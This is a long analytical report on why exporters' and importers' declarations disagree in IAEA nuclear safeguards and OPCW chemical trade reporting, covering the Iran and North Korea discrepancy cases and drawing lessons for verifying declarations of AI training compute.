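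The number of batches can also differ between the shipper's and receiver's reports. Frazar and colleagues describe receivers recording one shipped batch as several, or combining several into one. The total weight may be correct in both reports even though no line in one matches a line in the other.

A wrong country code can prevent both software and people from matching an export with its import. In an example from Nardi, country A ships material to country B but enters the code for country X. Country B correctly reports a receipt from A, but under a different batch name. The shipment stays unmatched until someone finds the errors. X would presumably receive an import communication about material it had never ordered, and its reply might be the first sign of the mistake.

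By 2016, some exporters were giving the foreign plant's code as well as the country's, which should help but adds another code that can be wrong. In one exercise at the Oak Ridge meeting, an exporter's report gave the code of a plant that had already closed. Plants within a country may also use different codes to describe the same material.

In another exercise, a fictional state, Neptune, reports an export and learns two weeks later that the ship had mechanical trouble and returned without delivering it. Neptune's report was accurate when it was filed, but no receipt will arrive. Unless Neptune corrects its account, the shipment will stay open indefinitely and its books will show less material than the country holds. If the agreed handover point was the loading of the ship, the importer became responsible for material it never received, and the two states would have to agree on how to transfer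 responsibility back.

Late reports also cause difficulties, but Gilligan and colleagues concluded that inaccurate reports were the main reason for delays in matching. In 2019, the IAEA found that national authorities in 20 states with at least one safeguarded plant had limited ability to check operators' information for mistakes before passing it on.

All these failures show up in the records because at least one state has reported something. If neither the exporter nor the importer reports a transfer, the IAEA has nothing to match. If only the importer fails to report it, as happened with uranium Iran received in 1991, the IAEA depends on the exporter's report.

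### Voluntary reports from the nuclear-weapon states

The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to report transfers as other members do, but Nardi notes that they ship or receive the material in most international nuclear transfers. They therefore agreed to give the IAEA information about their exports and imports voluntarily, in a commitment published as INFCIRC/207.

The commitment leaves each state considerable freedom in how it reports. According to Gilligan and colleagues, the shipper may report a transfer that the receiver chooses not to report, which leaves nothing to match the shipper's report against. Even when both report, INFCIRC/207 does not require all the fields that other states must fill in under their safeguards agreements. The software cannot match such transfers, so IAEA staff must evaluate them by hand. Because nuclear-weapon states are involved in so much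 of the trade, these transfers probably account for much of the gap between the domestic and foreign match rates.

Voluntary reporting has given the IAEA a lot of information it would not otherwise have. However, a missing report is hard to interpret, because the state may have decided not to send one. If the United States and China also declared training compute voluntarily, a secretariat could not tell from their declarations whether the total for a training run was complete.

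### The proposed remedies

Many of the study's recommendations are mundane. Receivers should use the shipper's values and batch names, and shippers should send them the necessary details in time. Each national authority should have a permanent email address for questions about matching, so that messages still reach someone after an official changes jobs. Authorities should train their staff every year, meet their plants regularly, and know whom to call in the countries they trade with most.

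Other recommendations might require new legal powers. A national authority could match domestic transfers before reporting them, use software that warns of errors, and make all its plants use the same codes. Pairs of trading partners could agree to notify each other of shipments and confirm receipts promptly, so that they could correct many mistakes before the IAEA saw them.

The study also reports that states wanted the IAEA's quarterly and half-yearly lists to explain why each transfer had failed to match, since they cannot tell from a bare list of open items what to fix. They also suggested a secure web portal where governments could contact the IAEA and one another. For nuclear-weapon states, the study recommends examining INFCIRC/207 more closely, including its reporting thresholds, while taking care not to discourage voluntary reports. *Transit Matching for International Safeguards*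 (Gilligan, Oakberg and Whitaker, 2014) had called for a set of best practices for these states two years earlier.

Whitaker and colleagues proposed a more technical fix, in which both sides would report the identification numbers on uranium cylinders. States did not have to include these numbers in their reports, but the software could use them to connect two different batch names. This seems promising because a receiver can read the number off the cylinder without knowing how the shipper organises its accounts.

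The boldest proposal was to include statistics on each country's unmatched transfers in the IAEA's annual Safeguards Implementation Report, in the hope that embarrassment would make governments give the problem more attention. Nardi's figures show that a count taken too early would include many shipments that were still at sea or whose receipts were not yet due, so the IAEA would first have to define what counts as unmatched.

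It is unclear how many of these ideas governments or the IAEA adopted, or whether the group met again after two years, as the study recommended. American officials continued to work on the problem. *Enhancing Transit Matching Outcomes Using Objective Data Analytics* (Dessaules, Meehan and colleagues, 2018) examined US experience of matching exports with foreign receipts and the factors that affect the results. The United States has exported more than 380,000 tonnes of nuclear material to over 45 countries since the mid-1950s.

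The IAEA's implementation report for 2019 gives worldwide totals for each type of accounting report the agency received, but no match rate alongside them. The report was restricted. The Director General asked the Board to release only the safeguards statement and its background summary, so even a country-by-country table in the full report would have been meant for governments, not the public.

Frazar and colleagues built a prototype in which states would post transfers to a shared blockchain ledger. The software would compare entries as they arrived and score each possible match from 0 to 1, deducting for differences in weight, date and number of items. Inspectors could then see why a pair had failed to match. The researchers acknowledged that ordinary software could compare entries immediately and score the matches, and that only the tamper-evident record needed a blockchain.

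The prototype would not have solved the oldest problem, because the software still scored two entries only if they had the same batch name. It also deducted points for differences in weight, which combined the two questions that the shipper's-value rule keeps separate. Because of a limitation in the development tool, matching worked only if every national authority could read the others' records, which the researchers said would not be feasible in the real safeguards system.

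## Two nuclear discrepancies that led to demands for access

Governments can resolve most unmatched transfers by correcting a code or sending a late report. When a state's explanation doesn't settle a discrepancy, the IAEA may want to see records or sites the state has not offered to show. This happened in 1992, when samples of North Korea's plutonium and nuclear waste did not match its declaration, and again in 2003, when the IAEA learned that Iran had imported uranium 12 years earlier without reporting it. Iran eventually showed inspectors the uranium, but North Korea refused to open two sites, and the IAEA reported the country to the UN Security Council.

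### From a letter to a special inspection

*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), the model agreement better known as INFCIRC/153, gives the IAEA several ways to follow up a discrepancy. The relevant provisions have the same numbers in the Iranian and North Korean agreements.

| Step | Paragraphs | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | 69 | The IAEA asks the state to explain or expand on a report | The question must be relevant to safeguards |
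| Routine inspection | 72, 76(c) | Inspectors compare reports with plant records and measure material | Inspectors see only agreed points and the records |
| Ad hoc inspection | 71, 76(a) | Inspectors check a state's first declaration and later changes | There must be signs that nuclear material is present |
| Special inspection | 73, 77 | Inspectors see additional information or places | The state must agree |
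| Demand by the Board | 18 | The Board tells the state to act without delay | The Board must consider the action "essential and urgent" |
| Referral | 19 | The Board reports to the Security Council that the IAEA cannot rule out diversion | The state must first have every reasonable chance to reassure the Board |

Most mismatches never need an inspection of their own. Paragraph 72 lets inspectors use routine visits to look into shipper-receiver differences and material unaccounted for.

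A special inspection goes beyond the usual schedule or the usual places. Its main inspection trigger is the IAEA's own judgement that a state's information, including its explanations, is "not adequate". The condition contains no quantity. A mismatch of a few grams could meet it if the explanations were poor, while a mismatch of many kilograms might not if they were convincing. (The OPCW's challenge inspections begin differently, with a request from another member state.)

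Even after the IAEA has made that judgement, it must consult the state, and paragraph 77 allows extra access only "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the question can go to the Board of Governors, the 35 countries that oversee the IAEA, and then to three arbitrators. Each side has 30 days to name one arbitrator, and those two have another 30 days to choose the third, so just setting up the tribunal could take two months. Paragraph 18 lets the Board demand action without waiting for this process.

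### Iran's unreported uranium

In June 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, told the Board about the Iranian uranium in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). The IAEA had repeatedly asked another country about transfers of nuclear material to Iran, and that country had only recently confirmed them. Arms Control Today identified the supplier as China, which did not join the NPT until 1992. When the IAEA raised the transfers during ElBaradei's visit to Iran in February 2003, Iran acknowledged receiving natural uranium in 1991, in the form of 1,000 kg of uranium hexafluoride, 400 kg of uranium tetrafluoride and 400 kg of uranium dioxide.

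The IAEA must have had some lead before China's confirmation, or it would not have known to ask, but ElBaradei did not identify it.

Iran wrote to the IAEA on 26 February that it had not thought a report was necessary, because it read Articles 34(c) and 95 of its agreement as requiring one only for amounts above one effective kilogram. Its arithmetic was correct. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and its weight in kilograms is multiplied by 0.0001 to get effective kilograms. The three compounds weighed 1.8 tonnes but contained only about 1.33 tonnes of uranium, the rest being fluorine and oxygen. That comes to 0.13 effective kilograms, which is also the figure ElBaradei gave.

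ElBaradei answered that Iran had confused two obligations. Under Article 34(c), uranium pure enough for enrichment or for making fuel comes under full safeguards when it enters the country, so the state must report the import whatever its size. Article 95 also requires the state to notify the IAEA in advance, but only if the import exceeds one effective kilogram. An agreement on training compute might also require advance notice of large runs, and it would have to make clear that host states must still declare smaller amounts of computing afterwards.

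Article 95 also applies only to imports. Iran had left later processing out of its reports too, including the conversion of most of the tetrafluoride into uranium metal in 2000.

Iran filed the missing import report on 15 April 2003, more than 11 years late. By then inspectors were already trying to account for the material. Iran said it had not used any of the hexafluoride and showed the IAEA three cylinders, one large and two small. When inspectors checked them in March, one of the small cylinders was lighter than declared. Iranian officials said 1.9 kg had escaped through leaking valves on the two small cylinders. In April they added that they had noticed the leaks only a year before.

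In August, ElBaradei issued a second IAEA report, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). By then Iran had suggested that some hexafluoride might have evaporated, since the storage area reached 55°C in summer. Inspectors took swabs there to look for traces of uranium.

The missing 1.9 kg mattered because Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and maintained that it had developed the centrifuges without ever testing them with uranium. The IAEA's centrifuge experts concluded that nobody could reach the level of technology at Natanz from published information and computer simulations alone, without testing the machines with uranium hexafluoride.

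The IAEA also wanted to take samples at a Tehran workshop belonging to the Kalaye Electric Company, where Iran had made centrifuge parts. Iran at first declined, arguing that such visits were compulsory only for states with an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that widens the IAEA's access. Since a workshop making parts is not a nuclear facility that a state must declare, the IAEA could only appeal to Iran's stated policy of openness. Iran let inspectors into part of the workshop in March and all of it in May, but did not allow sampling until August. By then it had altered the premises considerably, and ElBaradei warned that the changes might affect the results.

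The samples nevertheless contained particles of enriched uranium, some of it highly enriched, according to a later IAEA report. Inspectors re-examined the cylinders in September. In a letter of 21 October, Iran admitted that it had used the imported hexafluoride to test centrifuges at Kalaye between 1998 and 2002, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*.

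It is unclear how much the missing 1.9 kg contributed to this admission, since the expert assessment and the samples supported the same conclusion. The gap was still a real clue, though it amounted to only about 0.00013 effective kilograms. A discrepancy threshold based on the amount of material needed for a bomb would have excluded it.

The tetrafluoride revealed more undeclared work. Iran told the IAEA that it had done 113 experiments to make uranium metal from the tetrafluoride, although none of its existing or planned reactors needed metal fuel. Laboratory analysis of one tetrafluoride sample then found depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium and was not in Iran's declared inventory. Iran said that a laboratory had made tetrafluoride around the 1990s from depleted uranium imported in 1977. As late as July 2003, Iran had denied doing any experiments of this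 kind.

The dioxide was harder to trace. Iran had dissolved some of it to test chemical processes, irradiated some in a research reactor and made some into pellets. Inspectors visited all three sites that had received waste from these experiments, but they could not measure the waste that Iran had already disposed of near Qom. The IAEA classed that waste as discarded on the basis of Iran's explanations. Iran had also mixed some of the imported uranium with other material. The IAEA could no longer check all of Iran's late declaration by measurement, even if the declaration was accurate.

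The IAEA relied on questions and on visits that Iran accepted, and did not invoke its power of special inspection over the uranium. ElBaradei found that Iran had failed to meet its obligations, but in remarks published by the IAEA (2003) he described these as failures to report properly, which Iran should correct. In response, the IAEA's *Statement by the Board, 19 June 2003* (2003) expressed concern but did not formally declare Iran in non-compliance.

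The list of omissions grew as the investigation continued. Security Council Report's *GOV/2004/83* notes that the IAEA had identified 15 failures by Iran since 1985. The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, three years after Iran had acknowledged importing the uranium in 1991. By then, that import was only a small part of the case.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. In May, North Korea sent the IAEA its initial report, which should have covered all its nuclear material subject to safeguards. It declared a small quantity of plutonium and said it had reprocessed reactor fuel only once, in 1990, at the Radiochemical Laboratory, a nearly finished plant in Nyongbyon. (Reprocessing means dissolving used fuel and separating the plutonium from the waste.) The IAEA's *Report by the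 Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes what followed.

Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste. If both had come from the same fuel in a single operation, their isotopes should have been consistent with each other and with the fuel's time in the reactor. Laboratories can also estimate when a plutonium sample was last purified. Reprocessing removes americium-241, which then builds up again as plutonium-241 slowly decays, so the amount of americium indicates how long ago the purification took place.

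Inconsistencies began to appear in July 1992. Hans Blix, then Director General of the IAEA, explained them in a briefing to the Security Council (IAEA, 1993). The waste samples indicated that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared, and the plutonium samples indicated that it had waste it had not shown. The analyses also suggested several reprocessing operations, not one. Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves that did not match, which meant that two more gloves should exist somewhere. The samples could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

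For about seven months, the IAEA tried to resolve the inconsistencies without a formal demand by taking more samples, asking for operating records and questioning North Korean officials. In September 1992, North Korea let IAEA staff briefly visit two sites. One was unrelated to nuclear work. The other appeared to be a one-storey building containing military equipment, but satellite pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor that landscaping now hid. Other pictures showed that someone had covered what looked like a waste store with earth, removed the road to it and planted trees. A United Nations document identifies the United States as the source of the pictures.

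The IAEA focused on waste because it is hard to hide. Blix estimated that separating a kilogram of plutonium produces about 200 cubic metres of waste, whereas a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist.

North Korea's minister of atomic energy had earlier invited IAEA officials to see any site they wished, whether or not it was in the initial report. Blix first tried to use this invitation because he thought North Korea would accept an informal visit more readily than a special inspection. At a meeting in Vienna that began on 30 November, the minister did not refuse a visit but objected that taking samples would not be normal. Senior IAEA officials went to Pyongyang in January 1993, and an inspection team then spent nearly two weeks in discussions there, but neither group got access to the sites or a satisfactory explanation.

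On 9 February 1993, Blix formally requested a special inspection under Article 73(b). He asked for historical operating records, waste records, and access to the two suspected waste sites to take samples. North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the IAEA was using information from a third party. The IAEA replied that military sites were not exempt from inspection, and that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration. It offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets, provided that inspectors could still take samples.

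On 25 February, the Board decided that access was "essential and urgent", the condition set by Article 18. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would withdraw from the NPT. Withdrawal requires three months' notice, and the IAEA pointed out that the safeguards agreement would remain in force during that period. Four days later, North Korea said it could not receive the inspectors.

On 1 April, 51 days after the formal request, the Board found that North Korea was not complying with its agreement and that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had gone to weapons. It decided to report both findings to the Security Council. Neither finding required proof that North Korea had hidden any plutonium. Refusing access was enough for the first, and the second was based on the IAEA's inability to verify.

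The referral did not get the IAEA access to the two sites. According to a United Nations document, the North Korean minister told the IAEA in September 1993 that it must not insist on inspection as the only solution. Nine years later, the IAEA reported that it still could not verify the 1992 declaration.

### A second state's report and a laboratory result

China's confirmation was simple evidence, and Iran did not dispute it. But the IAEA obtained it about 12 years after the shipment, and only by asking repeatedly. The confirmation also covered only what had crossed the border. To learn what Iran had done with the uranium, inspectors needed scales, swabs and laboratory analysis.

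North Korea had made its plutonium at home, so no other country's accounts contained a matching entry. The IAEA instead compared two products of the same process, which showed that the declaration was probably wrong. But the comparison could not show how much plutonium was undeclared, and the obvious way to find out was to sample waste at sites North Korea controlled. A state that refuses access can leave such a discrepancy unresolved indefinitely.

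Each host state is the only one to declare its part of a training run, so that part is more like North Korea's plutonium than Iran's uranium. Any independent record of the work might also be inside that country.

### Do discrepancies trigger inspections?

Neither case suggests that a large enough discrepancy automatically triggers an inspection. In North Korea, inspectors were already at work when they found the discrepancy. It led the IAEA to request a special inspection, which never took place. In Iran, inspectors checked the uranium without a special inspection, after Iran had acknowledged it.

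Blix told the Security Council that mistakes in states' reports are common and that closer investigation normally clears them up. He also said that the IAEA had never before used a special inspection for an undeclared site. Seventeen years later, Olli Heinonen, who had recently left his post as head of IAEA safeguards, wrote in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* (2010) that the agency was still reluctant to use this power. He argued that the Syrian case clearly called for a special inspection and that the agency's reluctance was damaging its credibility.

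There is a case for restraint, though, because a formal demand is a public accusation, and if the state refuses, the IAEA can do little except go to the Board. Blix tried the informal route first largely for this reason. Iran's gradual concessions in 2003 also produced a good deal of information, although the delay gave Iran time to alter the Kalaye workshop.

The Board decides for itself how quickly to act. Under the IAEA's founding statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council, and in North Korea's case it made the finding and decided to report it on the same day. In Iran's case, inspectors had found traces of uranium at undeclared sites, and Iran had given no credible explanation of them since 2019, according to Newsday (2026). The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but put off its report to give the country more time, and it deferred the report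 again that September, according to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026).

In June 2026, the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution calling information and access "essential and urgent", the words it had used about North Korea. It had already used them about Iran in an earlier resolution, which passed 26 to 2, according to the International Crisis Group. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, 15 months after the finding. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) noted that sanctions were unlikely to follow because Russia and China, which had both voted against the resolution, can veto them.

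Access still depends on the inspected state's cooperation. Iran has not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable" (IAEA, 2026). Four Western governments replied in November that there was no technical obstacle to the inspectors' return (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

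The IAEA has been unable to check Iran's most highly enriched uranium since the bombing. Its last estimate was 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, or about 159 effective kilograms. By that measure, the stock is roughly 1,200 times the size of the 1991 import, which inspectors examined within weeks after Iran acknowledged it.

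## Why importers' and exporters' chemical declarations disagree

The IAEA compares reports of individual shipments, but the OPCW compares the exporter's and importer's totals for the whole year. Where the trade is large enough to compare, the two totals usually disagree. For 2023 they did so in 567 of 807 cases (70%). The causes the OPCW has documented are mostly clerical mistakes and differences between national rules, and some of these causes would also distort a total of training compute.

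### What each government adds up

Aggregate national data cover the chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), each state has 90 days after the end of the year to declare how much of each Schedule 2 chemical the whole country produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported. For Schedule 3 chemicals it declares only production, imports and exports. It also breaks down imports and exports by partner country.

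States do not have to declare small amounts or weak mixtures:

| Chemical | Declaration threshold (national total for the year) | Exempt mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, Part A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 1% or less |
| Other chemicals in Schedule 2, Part A | 100 kg | 1% or less |
| Schedule 2, Part B | 1 tonne | 30% or less |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 30% or less |

Part A lists toxic chemicals, and Part B lists ingredients someone could use to make them or other chemical weapons. The asterisk marks BZ, an incapacitating agent. Some mixtures containing between 1% and 10% of a Part A chemical are also exempt from declarations of production, processing and consumption, but not of trade.

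The threshold applies to the national total for each activity. Suppose a country exports 25 tonnes of triethanolamine, the shampoo ingredient in Schedule 3, to Brazil and 40 tonnes to Kenya. Its 65-tonne total exceeds the threshold, so it must list both customers, although it may write "<30" for Brazil instead of the exact amount. If it exported only the 25 tonnes to Brazil, it would not have to declare any exports.

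For a mixture above the concentration limit, the state counts only the scheduled chemical in it. If it imports 100 tonnes of a mixture that is 40% triethanolamine, it adds 40.0 tonnes to its total.

The declarations do not list individual shipments or companies, so the secretariat cannot pair shipments with receipts as the IAEA does. Each government works out its own total, and the guidelines do not call for the importer to copy the exporter's figure, whereas a nuclear plant copies the shipper's weight.

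### When a difference counts as a discrepancy

Under the OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form*, a transfer discrepancy is a difference between the exporter's and importer's declarations that exceeds the chemical's declaration threshold. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) describes two cases. In one, the exporter declares more than the threshold and the importer declares nothing. In the other, both declare the trade, but their figures differ by more than the threshold.

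If E is the exporter's figure, I is the importer's and T is the threshold, there is a discrepancy when:

|E − I| > T

A missing declaration counts as zero, so the OPCW uses the same quantity for both its declaration threshold and its discrepancy threshold. This is simple but has some odd effects.

First, the tolerance does not depend on how much the countries trade. If an exporter declares 50 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and the importer declares 22, the 28-tonne gap does not count as a discrepancy, even though it is 56% of the exporter's figure. If they declare 5,000 and 4,960 tonnes, the gap is only 0.8%, but it does count because it is 40 tonnes. The statistical limits for nuclear shipments grow with the size of the shipment.

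Near the 30-tonne threshold, a small difference can also become a large discrepancy, depending on the importer's other suppliers. Suppose the exporter records 31 tonnes and the importer records 29. If the importer bought none from anyone else, its total is below 30 tonnes and it declares nothing, so the secretariat finds a 31-tonne discrepancy. If the importer also bought 10 tonnes elsewhere, its total is 39 tonnes, so it has to list the exporter and can give the quantity as "<30". In the OPCW's guidance, "<30" set against 32 tonnes does not count as a discrepancy, so 31 tonnes should not either.

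Rounding could have a similar effect on very large trades, because states declare quantities to three significant figures. If an exporter records 12,349 tonnes and the importer records 12,351, they declare 12,300 and 12,400, so a 2-tonne difference becomes a 100-tonne one. Rounding can only create a gap that large in trades above 10,000 tonnes, so it probably explains few cases.

### Seven transfers in ten

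The table shows the results for 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2023. The 2019 figures come from the Stimson Center's page. The 2021 figures come from a draft annual report by the OPCW (2023), the 2022 figures from its report a year later, and the 2023 figures from the next report (OPCW, 2025).

| Year of trade | Transfers declared | Above the threshold | With discrepancies | Rate | States involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
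| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2021 | 1,625 | 831 | 618 | 74% | 94 |
| 2022 | 1,679 | 835 | 592 | 71% | 94 |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

The rate fell by four percentage points between 2021 and 2023, but only to about its 2019 level. The Stimson Center found that the rates in earlier declarations, back to 2017, were consistent with the 2019 rate.

The OPCW issued the report with the 2023 trade figures in late November 2025. If it keeps to that timetable, its report on 2025, with the 2024 trade figures, should come out around the end of 2026.

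Since the declarations do not list shipments, a "transfer" here presumably means one country's exports of one chemical to another country over a year. A single forgotten shipment can make the year's figure wrong, so governments may misreport far fewer than 70% of shipments. Mistakes can also cancel out. For example, an exporter that leaves out one 40-tonne shipment and counts another twice will still declare the correct total.

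About half of all transfers are below the threshold. When these are included, 35% of transfers had discrepancies in 2023. The OPCW reports that states traded about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals and 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals that year, but it does not give the tonnage in dispute. A 70% discrepancy rate could therefore mean that the two sides disagree about a large or small part of the trade.

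### Wrong units, wrong names and wrong countries

The OPCW calls drafting errors one of the most frequent causes of discrepancies. An official may type the wrong number or confuse tonnes with kilograms. "1,500 tonnes" means fifteen hundred tonnes in some countries and one and a half in others. Officials also sometimes report volume instead of weight. A litre of phosphorus trichloride, a Schedule 3 chemical, weighs about 1.57 kg, so someone who entered 100,000 litres as 100,000 kg would understate the quantity by 57 tonnes, which is enough by itself to cause a discrepancy.

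Misidentified chemicals are another common cause. In an example from the guidance, the exporter declares 55 tonnes of one Schedule 3 chemical, methyldiethanolamine, and "<30" tonnes of another, triethanolamine. (It has recorded 11 tonnes of the second.) The importer declares 20 and 32 tonnes. The exporter then checks its records and finds that 20 tonnes it had listed as methyldiethanolamine were really triethanolamine:

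| Chemical | Exporter's first figure | Importer's figure | First gap | Exporter's corrected figure | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methyldiethanolamine | 55 t | 20 t | 35 t | 35 t | 15 t |
| Triethanolamine | <30 t | 32 t | not compared | 31 t | 1 t |

The 35-tonne gap shrinks to 15 tonnes, which is below the threshold, so the discrepancy comes off the secretariat's list even though nobody has explained the remaining 15 tonnes. When the OPCW treats a discrepancy as resolved, the two figures may still differ by up to 30 tonnes.

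Sometimes both governments describe the same goods correctly but in different ways. The guidance gives the example of a mixture of two Schedule 2 chemicals that has its own registry number. The exporter declares 58 tonnes of the mixture, and the importer declares 22.6 tonnes of one ingredient and 35.4 tonnes of the other. The importer's figures also total 58 tonnes, but the secretariat's comparison produces three discrepancies, one for each registry number. A count of discrepancies can therefore exaggerate the number of underlying problems.

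Governments may also name the wrong country. Suppose a Brazilian company ships 50 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to Poland through Rotterdam, and Brazil lists the Netherlands as the destination. The Netherlands has no import to declare because the chemical only passed through, and Poland declares an import from Brazil that Brazil has not listed, so one wrong entry produces two discrepancies. A government may also not know about chemicals that enter or leave a free-trade zone under its jurisdiction, and so may not declare them.

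A shipment in transit at the end of the year also causes two discrepancies, one in each year. If 50 tonnes leave in December and arrive in January, the exporter counts them in the first year and the importer in the second. This matters less when trade is steady, because shipments arriving in January from the previous year offset those that leave in December. The effect should be largest for countries that trade in occasional large shipments. A training run that continued past New Year would cause the same problem if host states declared their computing by calendar year, although a secretariat could avoid it by asking for totals by run.

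### When each country follows its own rules

Mixtures can cause errors in either direction. If the exporter counts the whole 100-tonne mixture in the earlier example and the importer counts only the triethanolamine, the exporter will declare 100 tonnes and the importer 40. The exporter has made a mistake and should correct it.

Declarations of mixtures can also differ without either state making a mistake, because the Convention lets states set stricter concentration limits than the agreed ones. In another of the OPCW's examples, the exporter counts mixtures with more than 10% of a Schedule 2 Part B chemical, while the importer uses the agreed limit of 30%. The exporter declares 25.8 tonnes and the importer 21. The 4.8-tonne gap is well over the 1-tonne threshold, but neither government has to change its figure.

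National weight cut-offs are harder to defend. The guidance describes two countries that each ask for reports only from companies trading at least one tonne of a Schedule 2 Part B chemical, which is also the Convention's threshold. The exporting country declares 1.2 tonnes and the importing country declares 2.6, a discrepancy of 1.4 tonnes.

Suppose three companies in the first country export 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 tonnes to a single buyer in the second. Only the first exporter reaches the reporting threshold, so its government receives one report and counts 1.2 tonnes. The buyer reports all 2.6 tonnes it imported. Both governments used the same threshold, and every company followed its own country's law. But the exporting government wrongly applied the threshold to each company's exports before adding them up, when the Convention's members had agreed to apply it to the national total.

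Under the guidance, however, a state does not have to amend its declaration for this reason, so the exporter's figure can stay at 1.2 tonnes.

This example is the closest to the problem of adding up the compute used in a training run. If a host state collected reports only from data-centre operators above a certain size, its declaration would omit the smaller operators' contributions and be too low, even if every report was accurate. Unlike the chemical exporter's missing 1.4 tonnes, that gap would not show up in anyone else's declaration.

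Some countries collect figures for any quantity of a chemical. The UK sets no minimum for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). In 2025, 253 British organisations supplied figures for the aggregate data. Only nine made the separate declarations required for larger Schedule 2 activities, and none did so for Schedule 3. A high cut-off might therefore miss most of the organisations that contribute to the UK's totals. But the UK's totals can still differ from those of a trading partner that collects less.

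### Attempts to make the figures agree

The Convention's members have long known about the problem. At their annual Conference in 2002, they agreed the guidelines that apply the thresholds to national totals. Before that, a state might have had to declare a few grams imported for research. The decision also made clear that the totals should include trade by individuals and trading companies, not just chemical producers. A government that followed the decision would avoid the error in the 1.2-tonne example.

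Rautenbach and Kumar explain in *Chemical Weapons Convention* that the Conference adopted guidelines on the words "import" and "export" in 2008 because members had no agreed understanding of them. Under the guidelines, an import or export is a physical movement of the chemical between states, and transit does not count. The importer names the country that dispatched the goods, even if they were made elsewhere, and the exporter names the intended destination. If a Belgian warehouse sends Poland a chemical made in India, Poland should list Belgium.

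These definitions deal with the Rotterdam problem, but states may choose whether to follow them. Both decisions cover how governments report data, but not how they collect it. An authority cannot report a shipment it never hears about, however clear the definitions are.

The OPCW has also tried guidance. Its *Declarations Handbook* (2013) added an annex on resolving discrepancies. That year, a conference reviewing the Convention noted that the discrepancies continued and asked for more work on their causes. In 2016 the annual Conference again recommended giving the matter more attention.

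Changing the customs codes looked more practical. Customs officers worldwide classify goods with six-digit codes, and many scheduled chemicals used to share a code with other chemicals. Phosgene, phosphorus trichloride and five other Schedule 3 chemicals shared the code 2812.10 until January 2017, when each got its own. The change covered the 33 most traded scheduled chemicals, although methyldiethanolamine still shares its new code with the closely related ethyldiethanolamine. Officials could then find most of the trade in these chemicals in customs records.

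The 2017 codes still left methylphosphonic dichloride, the chemical in the example with the 4.8-tonne gap, sharing a code with at least five other scheduled chemicals. An official also can't tell from a chemical's code how concentrated a mixture is, when the goods left the exporting country, or whether they were only in transit. And the code helps only if the customs service passes its data to the authority that prepares the declaration.

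In its *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017), the OPCW secretariat asked governments whether they collected data from companies, customs officials or trade licences, and whether customs had the legal power to share its records. It also asked which weight and concentration limits they applied, whether they had adopted the 2008 definitions, and whether they told the secretariat about shipments that left in one year and arrived in the next. The answers would show which countries' figures were likely to conflict. It is unclear how many governments replied or what the secretariat learned.

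In 2022 states discussed a prototype that, like the nuclear one, would record transfers on a distributed ledger. If both governments recorded each shipment in the same system when it happened, they could find many errors before calculating annual totals.

The most recent effort was a workshop in Madrid on 29 and 30 October 2024, where officials compared ways of identifying and resolving discrepancies. According to the OPCW's *Update on Events Organised by the Technical Secretariat* (2025), 28 people from 16 countries took part. All were from the OPCW's Western group or selected trading partners in Eastern Europe, so China, India and Japan were absent. That November, 200 people from 128 countries attended a meeting in The Hague that also covered discrepancies. Governments had already made their declarations for 2023, so neither meeting could have affected them.

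### Why the rate has barely moved

The secretariat reviewed states' explanations for discrepancies in 2015 and found that the most common causes were different national measures for carrying out the Conference's decisions and different ways of collecting data. The 2002 and 2008 decisions left data collection to each government, so they did not remove the second cause.

The OPCW's handbook lists weak legislation as another potential cause, because an authority may have no power to make companies report. At the end of 2022, 35 of the Convention's 193 members had not reported adopting any law to implement it, and another 36 had reported laws that covered only some of the basic requirements. The effect on declarations depends on how much these 71 countries trade, and many may trade very little.

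The annual reports do not break discrepancies down by cause, so it is hard to say how much each cause contributes. The secretariat's 2017 note puts differences between national systems first, while its later guidance describes drafting errors as among the most frequent causes. These accounts could both be true. Some discrepancies have no known cause, because states can answer that they have checked their data and found no error.

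The rest is inference. One likely reason declarations disagree is that they match only when both governments get the figure right. As a rough model, suppose every government has the same chance of declaring a given transfer correctly, and that their errors are independent. An agreement rate of 30% then implies that each is right about 55% of the time. If one country were always right, its figures would still disagree with its partners' 45% of the time. If every country improved from 55% to 70%, the agreement rate would rise only to 49%. Reforms that only a few governments adopt will therefore have little effect on the overall rate.

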